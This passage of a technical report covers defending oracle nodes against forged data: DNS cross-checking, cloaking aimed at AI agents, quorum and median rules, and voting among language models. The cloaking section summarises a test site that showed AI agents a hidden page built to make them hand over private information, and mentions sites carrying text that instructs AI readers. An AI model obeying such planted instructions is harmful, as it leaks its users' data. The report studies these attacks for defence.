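Yuan and colleagues considered four benign causes of disagreement. A cache may hold an address that the domain's owner has since replaced, which the direct query in step 4 corrects. A name server may list several addresses in rotating order, so DoX compares them as sets. Some servers give one address to users inside an organisation and another to everyone else. DoX handles this by sending the old address along with the new one, so a peer that has stored a different old address can report a different view of the domain instead of a disagreement. Finally, a content delivery network may direct each visitor to the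 closest or least busy server. DoX has no good way to handle this, so peers leave such names out of the checks.

Step 4 is the weak part of the design because it settles disputes by querying the authoritative server directly, and a route hijack could divert that query. The researchers tested DoX only in a simulation, based on 2.7 million real domain names. When they planted false records for .com, .net and .org in an ordinary simulated cache, they spread to names under those domains. With DoX, the peers removed each false record as soon as it produced a false reply.

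In *ConfiDNS*, Poole and Pai measured how often a name's address varies by region. Every day for a month, they looked up 40,000 names from about 150 sites on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research machines. Of these names, 91.5% had the same single address everywhere, 4.2% had the same set of several addresses everywhere, and only 4.3% varied by region.

ConfiDNS deals with regional names by consulting nearby peers, which are more likely to be in the same region. In a longer 2008 paper, Poole and Pai count 21 regions for www.google.com. The region around the Great Lakes and the American Midwest contained 35 of their sites, so each had many peers that could confirm its answer, but the region for Brazil contained only one site, which had no such peers. When they required matching answers from three of the ten closest peers, only about 1% of names failed, and ConfiDNS fails closed in those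 cases.

Choosing nearby peers makes agreement easier but can make the nodes less independent, because nodes in the same region are more likely to share a network provider and its weak points. Neither of the two papers measures this drawback.

ConfiDNS therefore also uses each name's address history. At every site, more than 85% of names kept the same address for the whole month, so a change in a stable address is somewhat suspicious, although the owner may only have moved the server. Even the strictest rule, which required seven peers to agree and the address to have been stable for 30 days, worked for 92% of names. For the rest, an administrator can approve particular names or addresses in advance.

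Some disagreements came from faults at individual sites. The worst site gave different addresses from all the others for an average of 469 names a day, apparently because of censorship. At another, a virus checker had wrongly flagged the researchers' machines as infected and was redirecting their lookups to a warning page. A third sometimes returned the address of its own school's web server, for no apparent reason. The addresses were wrong, even though these were not attacks in the usual sense, and a rule that requires several sites to agree rejects them without anyone having to find the cause.

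These measurements are about twenty years old, and the share of names that vary by region is probably much higher now that so many sites use content delivery networks. The insurer can avoid most of the trouble that DoX and ConfiDNS had to work around by comparing the gauge's readings instead of its addresses, since two nodes can reach servers in different cities and both receive 4.1 m.

### Nodes that all look like the same AI agent

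A server can also vary its reply according to who appears to be asking, which is called cloaking. Programs that fetch web pages send a User-Agent header, which names the browser or bot. If all seven nodes declare the same AI agent, they may all receive a page that the site keeps for that agent. Their replies will then match, wherever the nodes are, even though no human visitor would see that page.

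TIME magazine openly serves some AI crawlers a different version of its pages. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, fetched one health article repeatedly from the same computer, changing only the User-Agent. Requests identified as coming from the Chrome browser or Google's search crawler returned the normal 303-kilobyte page. Requests identified as coming from the crawlers for Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI's search index all returned an identical 13-kilobyte text version. On some other pages, the version for agents also contained advertising that the normal page lacked, such as a list of questions and answers about Ally Bank.

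TIME's chief operating officer discusses the product in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. The ads carry a "sponsored content" label, but Fast Company Middle East points out that the label may not appear in the AI's answer to its user.

Normalisation would make the advertisements harder to detect. *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026) found that the code around each advertisement contains a new identification number on every request. Seven nodes posing as the same crawler would therefore disagree if they compared the raw pages. A good transform function would remove the numbers, so the seven copies of the advertisement would match.

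Nodes can also disagree just because they run different client software. Lane's first tests, run with the command-line tool curl, wrongly suggested that TIME refused three of the AI agents. When Lane sent the same three agent names from a Python program, all three received the text version with advertisements. Programs differ slightly in how they open an encrypted connection, and TIME's delivery network was apparently refusing requests that had a bot's name but curl's connection details. Schmalbach reported two days later that TIME blocked two of these agents, perhaps for the same reason. Lane advises repeating any such test with a second, unrelated program.

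Cloaking can also be hostile. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, set up a test website that showed people an ordinary page and showed AI agents a different one, designed to make them hand over private information. The site misled a coding agent when it ran on each of the three models Zychlinski tried, and the server needed no access to the agents beyond their visit. However, one test site and three models from 2025 are a poor guide to how often this would work today.

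Zychlinski suggests that agents should vary the details that identify them and blend in with human visitors, which may be difficult. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes AI agents by their traffic timing, connections, headers and browser behaviour. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, studied seven agents that operate real browsers and detected all of them, mainly from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one. A node that just downloads a gauge reading does no typing or scrolling, so Wang's result matters more for agents that browse.

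A server can also recognise nodes by their network addresses. All the programs on one group of Internet Computer machines share the same address ranges, and an example request in the developers' guide declares the User-Agent "ic-canister". A server could pick out all 13 replicas and send them the same special reply. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) warns that a site could even tailor a page to one AI model, and somebody checking the site with a different model would never receive that page.

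### How PARALLAX separates cloaking from ordinary change

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) found in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that comparing one fetch of a page as an AI agent with one fetch as a browser is almost useless by itself as a test for cloaking. When they counted any difference in the text, they flagged 7.7% to 8.9% of popular sites for treating agents differently, but they also flagged 7.2% of sites when both fetches came from the same browser.

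Their system, PARALLAX, measures how much each page changes by itself and looks for differences beyond that.

1. PARALLAX fetches the page as Chrome, then under 15 other identities in random order, then as Chrome again. It adds a third Chrome fetch at a random point in the sequence. In the main test every request came from the same software on the same network, and almost all of them differed only in the User-Agent. One of the identities was ChatGPT-User, the name that OpenAI's systems declare when they open a page for somebody.

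2. It extracts the main text of each copy and measures how far apart any two copies are. The distance δ is the share of five-word sequences that the copies do not have in common:

   δ = 1 − (sequences in both copies) / (sequences in either copy)

   Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1.

3. It subtracts the page's ordinary change. If C₁ and C₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and A is the agent's copy, then the displacement is

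   Δ = min[δ(C₁, A), δ(C₂, A)] − δ(C₁, C₂)

4. It separately counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy and in neither of these Chrome copies, and subtracts the amount of new text that normally appears between two Chrome fetches. This catches a short addition to a long page, which would hardly affect the displacement.

5. It flags the page if either figure is above a threshold.

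Suppose a news site rotates its headlines, so the two Chrome copies are 0.10 apart. The agent's copy is 0.13 from the first and 0.12 from the last. The displacement is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, below the 0.05 threshold the researchers used in their main test. If the agent's copy had been 0.45 and 0.40 away, the displacement would have been 0.30, and PARALLAX would have flagged the page.

The thresholds are based on the third Chrome fetch. Site operators have no reason to treat this fetch differently from the other two, so any difference it shows must be ordinary change. Chen and colleagues used half of the sites to choose thresholds at which this fetch would produce a false flag on at most 1% of sites. On the other half, the rate was 0.9%.

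To measure how much real cloaking PARALLAX would miss, they also built 1,480 test pages from 40 articles and made changes that only AI agents would receive, from a few words to most of the page. PARALLAX found 97% of the changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. With only one Chrome copy to compare against, and the same limit on false flags, it found 77%. It did worst on small deletions, finding 42% of them.

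### What agents received on popular sites

The researchers applied PARALLAX to the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026. After they removed duplicates and domains that did not return a usable page to Chrome, 4,705 sites remained. The table shows the results for some of the identities when they sent requests from a university network.

| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the content |
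|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third fetch) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

A client that identified itself as ChatGPT-User received the same page as a browser on about 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and altered content on 5%. When the researchers fetched the flagged pages again four or five days later, 90% of the altered ones were still different for AI agents.

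Most of the alterations had little to do with AI. An unknown bot also received altered content on 2.9% of sites, typically because the site sent a shorter or simpler version to anything that was not a browser. Declaring an AI name raised that share by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues found text intended only for agents on just four sites, fewer than one in a thousand. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served agents a bank's sponsored text, which matches Schmalbach's report about TIME. The real number may be somewhat higher, because an automatic search for typical phrases found only one of the four and the researchers found the others by reading the pages.

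That search also found 77 sites whose pages for AI agents contained the kind of phrases people use to address or instruct an AI. On 76 of them, browsers received the same text, and comparing an agent's copy with a browser's copy cannot expose instructions that every visitor receives.

An insurer's nodes are more likely to be refused than to receive altered content. Government sites, including those of many river gauge operators, refused agents that fetch pages for users 26% of the time, but only 0.9% of the sites altered content for AI agents. Refusal also depended on where the request came from. Sites refused ChatGPT-User 21.2% of the time from the university network, 16.0% from a home connection and 11.9% from a data centre in Australia, though the last two figures come from a smaller sample of homepages. Nodes in different places can therefore get different replies to identical requests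 because only some are refused.

A refusal can also produce false agreement. If the transform function only strips out the variable parts, seven nodes may return matching copies of an "access denied" page, and a model that receives this page may still try to answer from it. Chen and colleagues had six open-weight models answer questions from both versions of a page. A refusal changed the substance of the answer 83 to 100 percentage points more often than ordinary page changes did. Extraction avoids this problem, since a refusal page contains no river level. Checking the status code that comes with every web reply is even simpler, and 82% of the refusals carried the standard code for "forbidden".

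Most of these refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. The researchers took 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of Claude-User and requested them through Anthropic's real fetching service, which sends the same name from addresses that Anthropic publishes. The real service received 77% of them. An insurer that gives its own nodes a well-known agent's name will also look like an impostor.

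Sites would refuse the nodes less often if the nodes claimed to be Chrome. When the researchers' simple, non-browser client did this from the university network, 61% of the refusals disappeared. They advise against it as a general practice because it would undermine the system of agents identifying themselves honestly, and they would rather agents sign their requests so that sites can verify them. However, they recommend that AI answer services fetch each page a second time as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. Occasionally fetching the page as a browser seems a reasonable compromise for the insurer, if the gauge's operator allows it.

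PARALLAX would probably miss a forged river level. Changing one word affects at most five of the five-word sequences on a page, so the displacement stays below 0.05 on any page of 200 words or more. The count of new words would not help much, because it excludes any sentence that mostly matches a browser's copy. For a decision that depends on one number, the insurer should extract the number from both copies and require an exact match. PARALLAX is better suited to pages whose whole text goes to a model.

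## Combining replies by quorum or median

Once the nodes' replies are comparable, the system needs a rule to combine them into one answer. For text, addresses and yes-or-no values, the usual rule is a quorum, which counts matching replies. For numbers that honest nodes may report slightly differently, most systems take the median, the middle value of the sorted replies. According to Chainlink's *SDK Reference*, developers can choose a rule for each field. The insurer could therefore take the median of the river level and still require matching replies for the station and the unit.

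### The two limits of a k-of-n rule

A k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of the n configured nodes to report an answer, has two limits:

- To get a false answer accepted, an attacker needs k nodes to report the same false value. Several different false values don't add up.
- To block every answer, an attacker needs n − k + 1 nodes to stay silent or report something else, because fewer than k nodes are then left to agree.

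Under the insurer's five-of-seven rule, an attacker therefore needs five nodes to deceive the insurer and three to block a result. The Internet Computer's documentation gives the network's threshold as "at least" two thirds in one place and "more than" two thirds in another, but with the usual 13 machines both mean nine. An attacker needs nine of them to deceive the network and five to block a result.

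The number of nodes an attacker needs to deceive the system and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1. Raising k by one means the attacker needs one more node to deceive the system but one fewer to block it, and only adding nodes can improve both. k should be more than half of n so that two conflicting values can't both qualify. Under a three-of-seven rule, for example, three reports of 6.9 m and four of 4.1 m would both qualify.

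Some products use similar thresholds with weaker rules. On Somnia, a blockchain whose programs can call AI agents, one setting completes a request once three of five machines return successful results, even if those results differ. eRPC, which sends blockchain queries to several data providers, can require two matching replies out of three. For some figures, it can instead use the highest of four replies, because providers that have fallen behind tend to return numbers that are too low. However, a single false high reply could decide the result.

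An attacker can reach k with any mix of dishonest and deceived nodes, since their false reports count equally. If four of the Internet Computer's 13 machines are dishonest, the attacker has to deceive only five of the nine honest ones. Those four can also block every answer if one more machine fails.

Security claims are often based only on the number of dishonest nodes. Allen and colleagues write that the usual committee of oracle nodes guarantees authentic data if, for example, less than a third of its members are malicious. But a committee of 13 with no malicious members would still report forged data if a route hijack deceived nine of them.

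### Mean, median and trimmed mean

In the river example, six nodes report 4.1 m and a deceived node reports 6.9 m. The mean is (6 × 4.1 + 6.9) / 7 = 4.5 m, which no node reported, while the median is still 4.1 m. A trimmed mean removes the same number of replies from the top and bottom of the sorted list and averages the rest. Removing one reply from each end also gives 4.1 m.

The table shows the effect of deceiving more of the seven nodes when the attacker gives each deceived node the same value, 6.9 m. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest replies.

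| Deceived nodes | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Five-of-seven quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 m | 4.1 m | 4.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 1 | 4.5 m | 4.1 m | 4.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 2 | 4.9 m | 4.7 m | 4.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 3 | 5.3 m | 5.2 m | 4.1 m | no answer |
| 4 | 5.7 m | 5.8 m | 6.9 m | no answer |
| 5 | 6.1 m | 6.3 m | 6.9 m | 6.9 m |

A median always produces a number, however badly the replies disagree. With four deceived nodes, that number is false, whereas the quorum gives no answer.

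The mean is less safe than it looks in the table, because the attacker could choose a more extreme value. A single node reporting 17.5 m would raise the mean to just over 6.0 m, and the insurer would pay. Such extreme reports do occur. *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the price of the cryptocurrency ether published by Chainlink's network of 31 nodes. In one round, 29 nodes reported between $3,861 and $3,892, and the other two reported about $27 billion. The mean would have been $1.7 billion, but the median stayed within the range of the other 29 reports.

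A trimmed mean fails in the same way when false replies outnumber the replies it removes from one end. If two of the insurer's nodes reported 100 m, one of those replies would remain after trimming and the result would be 23.3 m. Removing three replies from each end would prevent this, but it would leave only the middle reply, which is the median.

If fewer than half of the replies are false, the median stays within the range of the true ones. With seven nodes, an attacker must therefore falsify at least four replies to push the median outside that range. To see why, suppose that the median of an odd number n of replies is higher than every true reply. The median and all the replies ranked above it must then be false. There are (n + 1)/2 of these, which is more than half and contradicts the assumption. The same argument in reverse shows that the median can't be lower than every true reply.

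Taking medians field by field can produce a record that no node sent. Suppose the river stood at 4.1 m at 08:30, 4.3 m at 08:45 and 4.2 m at 09:00, and three nodes each received a different one of these readings. The median time is 08:45 and the median level is 4.2 m, but the level at 08:45 was 4.3 m. mmapped.blog's *Extending HTTPS outcalls*, by an engineer who helped build the Internet Computer, nevertheless recommends choosing each field separately, because a reply with a believable price may carry a false time. Requesting the level for a stated time also avoids this problem, if the insurer rejects replies for any other time.

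### How far an attacker can push the median

An attacker with fewer than half of the nodes can still move the median within the range of the true replies. Suppose the river is rising quickly and the seven nodes reach servers with slightly different readings: 5.7, 5.8, 5.8, 5.9, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 m. The median is 5.9 m and the insurer doesn't pay. If the attacker deceives the three nodes with the lowest readings into reporting 9.0 m, the sorted list becomes 5.9, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.0 m. The median is then 6.1 m, the highest of the seven true readings, and it triggers the payment.

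This matters most when honest replies are far apart. Zhai and colleagues measured the spread of reported ether prices in 72,711 Chainlink rounds between March 2021 and June 2025, excluding rounds with missing reports or suspicious outliers. The widest spread was from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, or 13.13% of the median, while the market was moving sharply.

The researchers then simulated ten dishonest nodes, the most that this network is designed to tolerate, all trying to push the price in the same direction. The effect depends on where those nodes' true reports would have been in the sorted list, so the researchers averaged over the possible positions. In the worst round, the ten nodes would have raised the price by 3.57% on average. In nine rounds out of ten, the figure was no more than 0.17%. Chainlink normally publishes a new ether price early only after a move of more than 0.5%, so the shift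 would usually be smaller than the error its customers already accept. However, an attacker can wait for one of the rare volatile rounds, when the shift can be larger.

Zhai and colleagues suggest replacing the median with a variant of the trimmed mean. If up to f nodes may be dishonest, the system removes the f highest and f lowest reports, takes every f-th report from the rest, and averages those. With n = 6f + 1 nodes, the highest and lowest prices that the dishonest nodes could produce differ by at most a quarter of the range of honest reports. With the median, the difference can approach the whole range.

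The drawback is that fewer false reports can defeat this method. For the insurer's seven nodes, f is 1 and the method is the same as the trimmed mean in the table. Two deceived nodes can distort that mean, while the median withstands three. The median is the better choice for an insurer worried about forged readings far from the truth, since true readings of one river at one time are rarely far apart.

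### When the nodes must agree with one another

So far, the insurer's own system has collected the replies in a single list. The nodes therefore don't have to agree on anything, and 2f + 1 of them are enough to keep the median within the range of the true reports when f nodes report falsely. However, anyone who controls the collecting machine controls the answer. A blockchain has no single machine that everyone trusts, so its nodes have to agree on which reports to count.

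Honest nodes can disagree if each takes the median of whichever reports reach it. Suppose four nodes report 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 m, and each waits for three reports before it calculates. A node that receives the lowest three gets 4.1 m, while one that receives the highest three gets 4.2 m. The engineer behind mmapped.blog proposed a design with this flaw, which a colleague later pointed out. A dishonest node can cause worse trouble by sending different reports to different nodes.

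Under the usual assumptions, a network needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to reach agreement despite f dishonest ones:

1. Dishonest nodes may stay silent, and an honest node cannot distinguish a silent node from one whose messages are slow. It must therefore be able to decide after hearing from n − f nodes.

2. Two honest nodes may hear from different groups of this size. Any two such groups have at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members in common.

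3. An honest member of both groups gives the same report to each, but a dishonest member may not. To prevent conflicting decisions, the groups must have at least one honest member in common, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1.

4. It follows that n must be at least 3f + 1.

With only three nodes, A, B and a dishonest C, node C could tell A that the level is 4.1 m and B that it is 6.9 m. If A and B each had to decide after hearing from two nodes, including themselves, they could reach different answers. With four nodes, each would wait for three, and any two groups of three share at least two nodes, so if at most one node is dishonest, they share at least one honest node.

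The main assumption is that the network may delay messages for an unknown period, after which it delivers them promptly. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2025) assume roughly this in *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0*. Other designs make different assumptions. For example, Zhai and colleagues mention an oracle protocol that needs only an honest majority but gives a looser guarantee about the value it reports.

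The insurer has seven nodes, which is 3f + 1 for f = 2, so they could reach agreement despite two dishonest nodes. The matching quorum is 2f + 1, or five, which the insurer already uses. But this bound only concerns the messages nodes send one another. A node that has received forged data sends the same false value to every other node, which doesn't prevent agreement, so the network can agree on a forged value.

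### One reporting round at Chainlink

In Chainlink's protocol, one node sets the list of reports and the other nodes check its work. The steps below follow the version that Breidenbach and colleagues describe, with n = 31 and f = 10.

1. One node acts as leader and sends the others a request for a reading. The nodes take turns in an order that outsiders can't predict, and they replace a leader that is too slow.

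2. Each node fetches the value, signs it and sends it to the leader.

3. The leader waits for 2f + 1 = 21 valid reports, then allows a short grace period for latecomers.

4. The leader sends the signed reports to every node. Each node checks the signatures and calculates the median itself.

5. The nodes confirm the result to one another in two rounds of signed messages. A node treats the median as settled only when it has matching messages from 21 nodes in both rounds, so a leader who sends out two different lists can't get two different medians settled.

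6. The nodes sign the final report. When it has f + 1 = 11 signatures, at least one of them must come from an honest node. The nodes then send the report to the blockchain, where a program checks the signatures and stores the price.

Breidenbach and colleagues designed the network to stop producing reports if more than ten nodes crash and to resume once enough of them recover.

The leader cannot forge another node's signed report, but it can leave reports out. A dishonest leader who has received all 31 can forward only the 21 highest and say the rest arrived too late. Zhai and colleagues, who studied an earlier version with the same reporting rule, calculate that ten dishonest nodes move the median by about 7 places in the sorted list on average if the leader is honest. If the leader is one of the ten, they move it by about 14.5 places, and the end of the list is 15 places from the middle.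 In the worst of the past rounds, the average shift would have been 8.47% of the price.

A dishonest leader also makes spoofing much easier. Suppose the leader and nine other dishonest nodes all report the same false price, and an attacker has deceived one honest node into reporting it too. The leader forwards those 11 reports and ten true ones. The median of these 21 reports is the 11th in order of price, which is false. If an honest leader had forwarded all 31 reports, the attacker would have needed to deceive six honest nodes.

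Zhai and colleagues think the most thorough solution is to hide the values from the leader until the list is fixed, much as a commit-then-reveal scheme hides answers from nodes that might copy them. They leave the details to future research. Reducing the share of nodes that could be dishonest would also help.

A developer can weaken the protection even if every node is honest. Chainlink's *SDK Reference* describes an optional cache that lets the other nodes reuse the first node's reply instead of sending their own requests. The cache is mainly meant to prevent duplicate orders or emails. If a developer turns it on for a data query, a forged reply to the first node can spread to all the others.

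### Flexible mode on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer has a flexible mode for data that changes too fast for replies to match. The machines agree only on which replies to deliver, and the program that made the request combines them by its own rule. mmapped.blog's engineer settled on a similar design after the faulty one.

The program sets how many machines send the request and the minimum and maximum number of replies it will accept. In an example from the Internet Computer's developer guide, five machines send the request and the program can receive its results once three have replied. The replies arrive in no particular order and without the names of the machines that sent them, so the program can't tell whether the same machine is repeatedly wrong or give more weight to machines with a good record.

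The program's developer can also easily choose too weak a rule. The example in the guide counts identical replies and lists the most common one first. If only three replies arrive and two of them give 6.9 m, the forged value tops the list, although the attacker has deceived only two of the five machines. The median of those three replies would also be 6.9 m. The program needs a threshold based on the five machines it called, so that missing replies don't make the attacker's job easier.

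According to the guide, a smaller group costs less but is easier for a single machine to skew. The gauge publishes a new level every 15 minutes, so for the insurer, requesting the level at a stated time and requiring matching replies is simpler and safer than flexible mode. Flexible mode would make sense if the gauge published a new level every few seconds.

### What the probabilities leave out

Suppose that an attack deceives each of seven nodes with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it deceives a majority is

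35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.27%. A system with only one node would be wrong 10% of the time, so the seven nodes appear to be about 37 times safer.

Now suppose the nodes also share a weak point, such as a common resolver, and an attacker exploits it 2% of the time, deceiving all seven. The chance of a deceived majority becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3%. Almost 90% of the risk now comes from the shared weak point. Requiring five matching replies instead of four would cut the independent part of the risk from 0.27% to 0.02%, but the total would still be about 2.0%. The insurer would gain far more by giving the nodes separate resolvers.

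Even the corrected figure is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed, because attackers don't choose nodes at random. They look for the easiest way to get k false reports. If the easiest way is through a common resolver with an unfixed fault, the probability entered as 2% in the calculation may be close to 100% for an attacker who knows about the fault. Attackers can also choose when to attack, for example when a market is volatile or a few nodes are offline for maintenance.

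Repeated attempts raise the chance of success here too. If an attacker tries on each of the gauge's 96 daily readings, a 0.27% chance per reading becomes about a 23% chance of at least one success in a day.

Calculations like these are still useful for comparing designs and estimating the effect of random faults. For deliberate attacks, it's better to list the ways an attacker could reach k false reports, estimate the cost of the cheapest, and compare that with what the attacker could gain.

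### Outvoting a false reply or raising an alarm

With a quorum or median, the system acts on the answer that most nodes support and ignores the rest. A system can instead do nothing whenever the nodes disagree, until somebody has investigated. This is a k-of-n rule with k = n. An attacker then has to deceive all seven of the insurer's nodes to get a false level accepted, but a single faulty node can stop every payment.

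An alarm that goes off when any node disagrees is much better at catching targeted spoofing than a five-of-seven quorum. In the August 2026 hijack, the false route typically reached 72% of networks. At that level, an attacker would capture at least five of seven independent nodes, enough to defeat the quorum, about 69% of the time. The attacker would capture all seven, enough to avoid the alarm, only about 10% of the time. Neither rule would help while the false route was reaching every network.

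The drawback is false alarms. In the Chainlink data, a network that required every node to report would have stopped in 13.46% of rounds, because at least one of the 31 reports was missing. An alarm for prices must also allow small differences, because honest nodes rarely report exactly the same price.

With a wide tolerance, alarms can be rare enough to investigate. Zhai and colleagues flagged rounds in which the highest or lowest report differed from the middle third of reports by more than about 8.5% of the price. They found 66 among 72,777 complete rounds, or little more than one a month over four years. They couldn't establish the causes without the nodes' internal logs. An operator who receives the alarm on the same day has a much better chance of finding the cause.

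An alarm can also run beside a system that works normally. *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Mizrahi and Schapira, 2024) describes Khronos, a "watchdog" for the program that sets a computer's clock over the internet. Khronos queries up to tens of time servers from a pool of potentially hundreds. The ordinary program controls the clock unless the clock's error exceeds a threshold set by Mizrahi and Schapira, in which case Khronos corrects it.

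Nodes can reject a suspicious median themselves. At Superform, a cryptocurrency investment service, validators calculate a median price, and before signing it each one can check that it isn't too far from the price it observed. Suppose the insurer's nodes did the same and a report needed five signatures. If an attacker deceived four nodes, the median would be 6.9 m, but the three nodes that had received 4.1 m would refuse to sign, so the insurer would get no report rather than a false one.

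The insurer can combine both methods by accepting the median only if at least five of the seven replies are within 0.1 m of it. It could also have someone investigate any reply more than 0.5 m from the median, even if the other nodes outvoted it. One outvoted report of 6.9 m doesn't change the payment, but it may be the first sign that an attacker has poisoned one resolver and is trying to poison the others.

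## Agreeing on the data or on the model's conclusion

A simple program can check whether a river level is above 6.0 m, so the insurer doesn't need a language model for that. Suppose the insurer also sells a policy that pays if the river authority's daily bulletin reports that flooding closed Mill Bridge. The bulletin is written in prose, so a model has to read it. The seven nodes could agree on the bulletin's text and then have one model read it. Alternatively, each node could fetch the bulletin, run its own model and vote on whether to pay.

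### What each design catches

If the nodes agree on the data, the system compares seven cleaned copies of the bulletin. Under the five-of-seven rule, it rejects any forgery that reaches fewer than five nodes, whatever the forgery contains. Chainlink handles replies from web interfaces this way. But the comparison doesn't catch errors in how the model interprets the text. If the authority "considered closing" the bridge and the model interprets that as a closure, the insurer wrongly pays out on a genuine bulletin. An intruder on the machine that runs the model can also change the answer after the nodes have finished.

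If the nodes vote on conclusions, the system compares seven yes-or-no answers. The vote can overrule a node that received forged data, or a model that misreads the bulletin when most of the others read it correctly. Voting works even when the copies would never match, for example because the nodes read different news sites.

The drawback of comparing conclusions is that forgeries and misreadings can count toward the same quorum. Suppose an attacker has deceived four of the seven nodes, and each honest node's model independently has a 10% chance of mistaking the true bulletin for a report of a closure. The attack fails if the nodes compare data. But if they compare conclusions, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of the three honest nodes misreads the bulletin and gives the attacker the fifth vote needed for a quorum.

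Voting on conclusions can also hide an attack. A forged bulletin that says the bridge closed for repairs leads to the same "no" as the true one, so nobody learns that a node is receiving forgeries.

In Chainlink's *AI-Powered Prediction Market*, an unaudited demonstration for developers, the model also fetches the data. Google's Gemini searches the web and returns an outcome with a confidence score. Nodes that compare these outcomes could expose a node that altered its result, but they would all depend on one company's model and search results.

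### When models word the same answer differently

When the nodes agree on the data, only one model writes an answer, so differences in wording don't arise. If the nodes instead vote on their models' conclusions, one model may write "Yes, flooding closed the bridge on Tuesday" and another "High water shut Mill Bridge". An exact comparison counts these as different answers, and the system fails closed even though every node agrees. Ogunsina and Ogunsina (2025), in *A Hashgraph-Inspired Consensus Mechanism for Reliable Multi-Model Reasoning*, point out that it can be hard to tell whether two texts agree, since one may add details without contradicting the other.

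On the Internet Computer's forum, Severin (2025) posted an answer from the platform's documentation chatbot, which suggested using the transform function to remove differences between models' replies. The function can remove a differing timestamp or request number, but it can't reconcile two paraphrases. For those, it would need the decision in a separate field.

GenLayer, a blockchain whose validators run language models, has a more developed method. One validator, the leader, fetches the data, runs its model and proposes a result. The others usually repeat the work and accept or reject the proposal. If a majority rejects it, a new leader tries. If the validators still can't agree, the transaction ends as "undetermined" and changes nothing. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* describes several ways to compare results:

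- The validators compare only the decision fields, such as "closed: yes", and ignore the explanation.
- They accept numbers within a tolerance, such as 2% for a price.
- A model judges whether two answers are equivalent under a principle that the developer has written.
- For open-ended text such as a summary, each validator's model checks the leader's version against the source without writing its own.

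Comparing decision fields is the best choice for a payment because it needs no further judgement by a model. However, the blockchain may also store the leader's explanation, which no validator has checked, so a program that later relies on it depends on the leader alone. GenLayer warns developers against validators that check only the format of the leader's result, since a false answer in the right format would pass.

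### Settling prediction markets with three models

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay if a stated event happens, and somebody must then decide whether it did. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (May 2026) gave this job to three models: GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, although the results tables list the first as GPT-4o. The 1,189 questions came from the exchange Kalshi, which had already settled them.

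For each question, a search service gave all three models the same set of up to ten documents. The study therefore tests voting among models but not independent fetching. A forged document would have reached all three, and Kota leaves that attack to future work.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| GPT alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
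| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate followed by a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

In the debate, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could then change its answer. Kota attributes the poor result to confident models persuading others to give up correct answers, but the study's counts don't support this. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so the models must have been doing almost as badly before they read one another's reasoning. The debate used different prompts, which may explain the poor result. Even so, the result doesn't support Ogunsina and Ogunsina's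 proposal that models exchange answers until they agree, which they have not tested.

Kota also examined whether disagreement between the models could show which questions need a human. When all three models agreed, they were right 88.34% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. A split vote is therefore a good reason to involve a person. Agreement is a weaker reason to pay, since all three models agreed on the wrong answer in about 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors.

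Confidence helped separate the correct unanimous answers from the wrong ones. The models agreed with high average confidence on 563 questions, and 97.87% of those answers were correct. Kota proposes settling only these questions automatically, about 47% of the total, and sending the rest to people. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new questions, because Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions that tested it. A forged document that plainly states a false outcome might also make all three models confident in that outcome.

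Some of the unanimous errors came from the shared documents. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. The documents listed other hosts but not Powell, so all three models wrongly answered no. Separate searches might have found the missing announcement. The models also had no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient, an option Kota recommends adding.

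Other errors came from the models themselves. All three were asked whether a budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. They found figures suggesting cuts of about $825 billion, but answered no because no document confirmed that the bill had become law.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A vote among more accurate models may therefore be less likely to correct the mistakes they still make.

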